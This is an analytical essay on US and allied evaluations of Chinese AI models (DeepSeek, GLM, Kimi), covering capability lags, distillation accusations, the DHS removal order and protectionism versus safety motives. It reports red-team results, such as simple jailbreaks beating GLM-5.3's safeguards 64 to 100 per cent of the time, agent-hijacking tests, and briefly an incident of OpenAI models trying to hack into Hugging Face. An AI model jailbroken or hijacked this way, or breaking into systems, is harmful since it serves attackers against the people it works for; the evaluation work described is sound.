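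Memorized code limits what anyone can conclude from tests that use public material, whichever country the model comes from. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the model has already learned the code. This is a reason to use private tests like PortBench and to read the records of how a model reached its answers. The broken instruction is a separate problem, and a company should worry about an agent that ignores a direct prohibition even if it might accept one that remembers old code.

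### Anthropic's study of a competitor

Anthropic published its own study of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), on 29 September. The study reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarized the study as putting the two models close together.

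Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. As with CAISI's security tests, the comparison is limited because Claude's safeguards presumably include Anthropic's filters, so the result is weak evidence that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 carelessly.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells a competing product and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if an unrestricted rival is dangerous. However, the parts of the study that others could check have held up well. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Irregular, Epoch AI and the Japanese institute all later reported strong results. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the model. Nobody outside Anthropic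 seems to have confirmed the rates of 64 to 100 per cent, though Irregular encountered no refusals, which is consistent with them.

Z.ai disputes that it was careless. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. They quote one observer who saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. They also report critics' reply that such protections are hard to enforce after people have downloaded the model. Of the protections Z.ai listed, only the trained refusals are part of the downloaded weights. Z.ai also argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have the tools that Anthropic had given to a small, selected group.

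### How far behind, by other people's measures

CAISI is part of a department that promotes American technology, so its estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones are more credible where others agree.

| Who measured | Models | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as NIST reads its data | V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
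| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| Lyptus Research | Open models | Length of hacking task a model can complete | 5.7 |

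The American and British institutes both found GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI used 70 of its own tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and gave each model five attempts per task. The two institutes work together, so their findings are not wholly independent, but Britain has less to gain from making American companies look good. UK AISI also found that the gap had been wider, at 6 to 10 months, for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

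On general ability, Epoch AI's average gap of four months is half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because Epoch AI follows whichever open-weight model is best at the time, while CAISI's figure is for a single model. Epoch AI also uses a different mix of benchmarks, and V4 Pro's results show how much the mix matters. The "eight months behind" finding applies to one DeepSeek model on CAISI's tests, and it would be a mistake to use it as a general measure of how far China trails the United States.

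Some of the disagreement arises because evaluators use different dates to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking. Its score of 160 on Epoch AI's index fell between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That gives a lag of six to seven months, the same figure as in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI's method would give only four or five months. Mantell and Stewart add that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

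A past lag also may not predict a future one. In July, UK AISI warned that its figures did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within about five months. By October the leading closed models had reached 171 on Epoch AI's index, and the earlier gap did not show how long an open model would take to reach that score.

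All these comparisons depend on how long each model is allowed to work. CAISI limits most agent tasks by a weighted token count. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts at 23 per cent, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds a further 2 per cent. UK AISI limits its network attacks to 100 million tokens. Higher limits can change the results considerably. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model could handle hacking tasks that take humans 10.5 hours, up from 3.1.

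An attacker's budget is in dollars, however. At the developers' prices, one of UK AISI's full-length network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same point, and V4 Pro did worse on the network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. But on tasks that a cheap model completes one time in ten, a limit on tokens makes it look much weaker than it would be for an attacker who can afford many attempts.

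## Who used the results, and who gained?

Members of Congress and Washington think tanks used CAISI's results more visibly than did the officials who restricted Chinese AI. The widest restriction so far, an order removing DeepSeek from civilian government systems, is based mostly on where the company stores its data. American developers stand to gain from such measures because Chinese rivals are taking their customers. Nvidia and many American businesses that use Chinese models would lose.

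### Rules on government use

NASA and the Navy had restricted DeepSeek before CAISI published its first report. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a legal blog post from Inside Global Tech, reports that the White House, Congress and state governments had also acted by mid-February 2025. It compares their concerns with those behind the federal purchasing rule against Huawei. CAISI's evaluation that September gave supporters of a ban new arguments for a bill they had already written.

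A law passed in December 2025 targeted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, along with other companies' products developed using "DeepSeek implementations". The order was dated 24 July 2026, but DHS made it public only in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). Agencies could request exceptions within 60 days, for example if removal would harm critical work. The order does not apply to private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

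Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the department's reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access to them, and the company collects personal information from its users. Security researchers had also found critical flaws in its iPhone app. The footnotes that Bot Mutiny names cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security company's analysis of the app.

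These are good reasons to remove the app and the API. The order also seems to cover products that run DeepSeek's weights on an American company's servers, and these reasons don't explain why an agency should remove those. To justify removing them, DHS says little more than that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's hijacking results are better evidence, because they came from the weights alone.

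The order names only DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wants to ban every foreign adversary's models from federal systems through his No Adversarial AI Act. The bill had not passed when he praised the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Such a law would apply regardless of test results. It would ban both DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 resisted all the known hijacking attacks CAISI selected for it.

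Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), would create more demand for measurement. It would require a government report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and annually for three years after that.

### Distillation and the accusation against Moonshot

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many problems, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains another model to reproduce them. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 to make smaller models. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to companies evading American developers' restrictions to do it.

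The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, and has no connection with CAISI.) The agencies describe resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, teams sharing premium subscriptions, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

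The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The last measure could harm innocent customers. For example, a research group that sends millions of unusual requests might get worse answers without learning why.

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek also conflict. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the period they give still ends before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The list also includes older models such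 as GPT-4o, so the mistake doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason to ask for the underlying evidence.

Much of that evidence is presumably in the American developers' own records. CNAS says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported distillation attacks and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* also mentions a report by xAI. These companies know best who used their services, but they also have a strong commercial interest in making these accusations.

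Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made the most specific accusation. He said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and had obtained advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned he might impose sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models in this way.

The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 lends some support to Kratsios, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model did well on general benchmarks but was much worse than American models at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer collecting Claude's answers would get many examples of good programming but few of attacks. A model trained on those answers would show the same imbalance.

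That is possible, but Moonshot may have put less work into hacking skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also fits the theory poorly. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models too, yet Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 came close to its own Mythos Preview at building attacks. CAISI's evaluations could not settle the matter, because a benchmark score can't show where a model's training data came from.

Distillation matters much more to Anthropic's business than to the safety of someone using Kimi K3. A model that can break into a company's network is equally dangerous whether it learned from Claude or from textbooks. But distillation lets a competitor use Anthropic's work to win its customers at a lower price. The agencies also present this as a national concern, calling distillation a threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

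### The House report of 20 November 2026

Two House committees produced the fullest congressional study of Chinese models. In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) described the study as an inquiry into national security and cybersecurity. By July, the same committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) had added economic security.

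The committees questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The committees found that such use was already common but hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and its customers may never learn where the model came from.

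Andrew Garbarino and Moolenaar, the two chairmen, compare this with Huawei. A House committee warned about the company's network equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because nobody can find and unplug every copy of a model.

The comparison works better for large organisations than for small ones. A start-up can change models with modest effort, but CNAS argues that a large company or ministry often can't, because it has trained the model on its own records and built its software and testing around it. Even so, replacing a model doesn't require sending engineers to thousands of radio masts.

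The House Committee on Homeland Security did use CAISI's work. It cites NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, along with Anthropic's study of the same model, and concludes that the United States can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The chairmen's own comparison puts GLM-5.3 five months behind Mythos Preview, only one month less than that. Their argument is stronger if it is about safety rather than the length of the gap, because a model that was too dangerous to release in April was still dangerous in September.

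The chairmen also give an example of actual harm. Attackers breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. As with earlier reports of criminals using DeepSeek, it is unclear what the model itself contributed.

The report's 12 recommendations include systematic government evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The two would work well together, since a warning about GLM-5.2 is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know its appointment software runs on that model.

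Other recommendations do not depend on the test results. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and they want an American open-weight initiative. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees had examined whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A good American open model would give companies another option, which a ban alone would not do.

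### CNAS: publish within 72 hours

In June 2026, CNAS proposed in Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major release from seven Chinese developers. Major releases would include new model families and upgrades such as R1-0528. CAISI would announce in advance which developers it planned to test, and other agencies would receive any classified results within 96 hours.

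Each assessment would cover at least agent hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship. CAISI tested all three in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek but left some of them out of later reports. The assessments would not have to cover price or market share, although CNAS separately wants a twice-yearly report on China's AI industry. CNAS asks Congress for $10–20 million a year for the Chinese evaluations alone, at least as much as CAISI's annual budget.

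Publishing results quickly would help buyers, who may start using a model on the day it comes out. It would also leave less time to catch mistakes like the wrong settings in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3. CAISI could reduce that risk by publishing a short result clearly labelled as preliminary and correcting it later.

CNAS's most useful argument is that officials should concentrate on what a Chinese model can do and pay less attention to how far it trails American ones. If a model can attack a power company without human help, a better American model does not protect the company. This argument is hard to reconcile with CAISI's habit of reporting a capability lag in months, from which policymakers can learn about the race but little about any particular danger.

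The report also shows how CAISI's findings can change when others cite them. CNAS writes that an American model cost 35 per cent less than R1, but CAISI had compared GPT-5-mini with V3.1. CNAS also says that "DeepSeek-based agents" are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, although NIST gave that figure only for R1-0528.

### From tests to standards to restrictions

In August 2026 Remler set out a broader plan in Just Security. He opposes an immediate ban, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. His plan has three steps:

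1. CAISI tests Chinese models and publishes the results, preferably with allied institutes.
2. NIST works with American developers on standards for a trustworthy model, with limits on weaknesses such as hijacking. A model that met them would count as safe, whether it was American or foreign.
3. The Commerce Department uses the evidence to restrict particular models, developers or uses.

The $60 million a year that Remler proposes for CAISI, six times its usual budget, would cover the regular tests in the first step.

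The standards would apply first to cloud companies and makers of business software. Remler reports that Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly said it specifically tested a Chinese model, R1, before hosting it. Microsoft now tells customers in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and that customers are responsible for judging their safety. A small company may assume that Microsoft has checked a model when nobody has.

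For the third step, Remler points to a Commerce Department programme that can restrict foreign information technology. It could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese APIs. He gives two precedents that would lead to very different uses of test results.

| | Kaspersky, June 2024 | Connected vehicles, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the department restricted | One Russian company's products | A category of vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction |
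| Reason or method | Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, and its antivirus software had deep access to users' computers | The rule defined which technology it covered |
| Equivalent for AI | Restrict a developer such as Moonshot because of its ties to Chinese security services | Restrict certain models for certain uses |
| Role of test results | Little or none | They could set the limits |

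The Kaspersky decision did not depend on how well the antivirus software worked. If the department treated Moonshot the same way, a perfect score from CAISI would not help the company. A rule modelled on the one for vehicles could be more precise. For example, it might bar power companies from using easily hijacked Chinese models in their control systems but let a publisher use them for translation.

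Remler believes, on the evidence so far, that no Chinese model would come close to meeting his standards, though GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks suggests that one might meet some of them. He also wants to go "on offense" by tightening chip export controls and stopping distillation, to make it harder for Chinese developers to build their next models. Those measures would weaken Chinese companies even if their models passed every test.

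### Customers and prices

American developers had much more to lose to Chinese competition in 2026 than when OpenAI made its request. *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives examples. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June and said its AI bill had been larger than its payroll. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase made models from Z.ai and Moonshot the default for its engineers. It cut its AI costs by nearly half, though part of the saving came from sending requests to suitable models and reusing stored text.

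Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max costs about 40 per cent as much as Claude Opus for input and 24 per cent as much for output. A company that spends $10,000 on Claude, half on input and half on output, would pay $3,200 for the same number of tokens from Qwen. This puts pressure on Anthropic's prices even when customers stay, because they can threaten to leave.

China Daily also reports that Chinese models processed 14.1 times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter in a week in late July. The figure is a poor guide to the whole market, since OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts also don't measure revenue. CNAS found some Chinese models on OpenRouter priced at a seventeenth of their American equivalents, and if that were the average gap, American models would still have brought in more revenue.

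OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore benefit from findings that made buyers nervous about Chinese models, and would benefit more from bans. The DHS order probably brings them little business, since few civilian agencies are likely to have relied on DeepSeek. The House committees' proposals for federal contractors and critical infrastructure would affect much larger markets, and OpenAI's proposed ban in allied data centres would have extended the benefit abroad. But CAISI's results have not always helped the developers. NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

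### American companies that want Chinese models

Nvidia has the opposite interest. It sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, so it can profit from Kimi K3 as well as GPT. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed concerns about Chinese models, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". His advice may be sound, but he has as much commercial reason to give it as OpenAI has to warn against DeepSeek.

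Coinbase, Lindy, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere benefit from having more models to choose from. So do cloud companies that earn money by hosting them, though Moonshot can claim a share through Kimi K3's licence. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Remler worries that customers would never see the terms. The House committees see such licences as a sign that Chinese developers will make customers pay once they depend on the models.

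Technology companies also defended open weights in an industry letter on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. According to Remler, the letter did not mention China. Its signatories can support open weights without favouring Chinese developers, and a rule against hosting downloadable models could hurt American ones too. But leaving China out also let them avoid saying what to do about a Chinese model that failed a security test.

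Open models are also useful in security. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to help fend off an attempt by OpenAI's models to hack into its systems. A company under attack may need a model that it can run privately and that won't refuse to analyse malicious code.

### The case for protectionism

Hartford makes the accusation most forcefully. He argues that DeepSeek had shown a company could build a strong model cheaply and give it away, which threatened American companies that charge high prices for access. In his account, the government responded with a report that called DeepSeek's models adversary AI and gave the public new reasons to fear them. He asks readers to imagine that China had published a similar report on Meta's Llama, and thinks Americans would have called it protectionism.

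A lot of evidence supports him. Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation by announcing that American AI dominates. The first point in NIST's summary was that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption", which treats having fewer users as a defect, like weak security. CAISI has a duty to defend American technology abroad, and it publishes much less about the dangers of American models than about those of Chinese ones. Officials have also based their restrictions on a model's developer or the developer's country, and have set no test that a model could pass to have the restrictions lifted.

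Hartford objects to the government calling its help for American industry security research, not to the help itself. As evidence of motive, he argues that the report would not exist if DeepSeek had not threatened American companies' market share. This part of his argument is weak, since safety is also a reason to test widely used models first.

Hartford has a stake of his own, because his work depends on developers releasing open models that he can alter, and restrictions on those models would make that work harder. But he concedes that sending sensitive data to DeepSeek's API is a real risk.

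### The case for safety

A company that wants to use GLM-5.2 for its customer service needs to know how easily a malicious email could hijack it. Few companies can run 20 or 30 kinds of attack themselves, and hosts such as Microsoft may leave the testing to them. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore safety in pursuit of lower initial costs. His claim is too sweeping, but a free public test would at least make it cheaper for companies to check a model's safety.

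Remler complains that Chinese developers publish few test results. Hartford would answer that DeepSeek published its weights, design and research papers, which is far more than OpenAI reveals about GPT-5. These are different kinds of openness. DeepSeek gives outsiders what they need to test its models, whereas American developers tend to publish more of their own safety results. Even with open weights, a buyer can't know how often a model helps criminals until somebody tests it.

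Remler also argues that government testers neglected Chinese models for years. UK AISI had operated since 2023 and published extensively on American systems, but Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed separately. On that view, CAISI's attention to China partly corrected an imbalance.

A commercial motive does not make a measurement wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can try to jailbreak DeepSeek's weights, and other governments' institutes have confirmed some of CAISI's hacking results. If OpenAI wanted the public to hear such results, that is a reason to check them carefully, and they have held up fairly well.

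True findings can mislead if officials publish them selectively. Suppose CAISI found the same flaw in a Chinese and an American model and published only the first finding. Its report could be accurate, but a buyer who switched to the American model would be no safer from that flaw.

### The Chinese response

After the DHS order became public, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. According to Bot Mutiny, neither the official notice nor TechCrunch's report on it included a statement from DeepSeek. CNAS says DeepSeek has not responded publicly to evidence linking it to the Chinese military.

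The preface to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of *Red Lines*, argues that the United States controls much of the world's software, payments and satellite navigation and has used that control as a weapon, for example by restricting Russia's access to American software after the invasion of Ukraine. It says Chinese AI could break this monopoly, so American hawks invoke "security threats" to lobby for the suppression of China.

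This explains why a ministry in Brazil might prefer a Chinese model despite CAISI's findings on hijacking and jailbreaking, though it doesn't refute those findings. An American provider can cut off access to a closed model, perhaps on the US government's orders, but nobody can take back weights that the ministry has downloaded.

Z.ai has replied more practically by describing the safety training and monitoring it applied to GLM-5.3. Chinese developers could go further by publishing how often their models resist jailbreaking and hijacking, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. This would do more to discredit an unfair American report than complaining about its motive.

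### Facts that would tell the motives apart

Many of the obvious clues fit both explanations. A ban based on nationality looks protectionist, but it could also reflect a belief that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate. Other facts would better distinguish between the two explanations.

| Fact | Would point to rivalry | Would point to safety | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a Chinese model that passes | It stays banned even for uses where Chinese law poses no risk | Restrictions ease | No rule rewards a pass |
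| What happens to an American model that fails | The result stays secret and nothing changes | Buyers get a warning, at least after the developer has had time to fix the fault | CAISI publishes few results about dangers in American models |
| Results that embarrass American companies | Officials suppress them | CAISI publishes them | NIST published V4 Pro's lower costs and CAISI published GLM-5.2's good hijacking results |
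| Who chose the tests | American developers steered CAISI towards their strengths | CAISI chose them according to the harm a failure could cause | CAISI says it chose the V4 Pro tests in advance, but has not published any correspondence about the choice |
| Which reports officials blocked in 2026 | Those that favoured Chinese models or embarrassed American ones | Those that might help attackers | Unknown |

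In August, Khanna asked Lutnick about the blocked reports. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he also asked why the White House had reportedly removed two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. Protectionism doesn't easily explain why CAISI stopped publishing propaganda scores, since they were among the results most damaging to Chinese developers. Disorder at CAISI, or a wish to avoid offending Beijing, would explain it better.

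The exceptions to the DHS order could provide another test of the government's motives. Suppose an agency asks to keep a DeepSeek model on an isolated American server, where it can't send data to China, and shows that the model resists hijacking as well as the American alternative. If CISA approves the request, the government's stated worries about data and security were probably the real ones. If CISA refuses, it should have to name a remaining danger.
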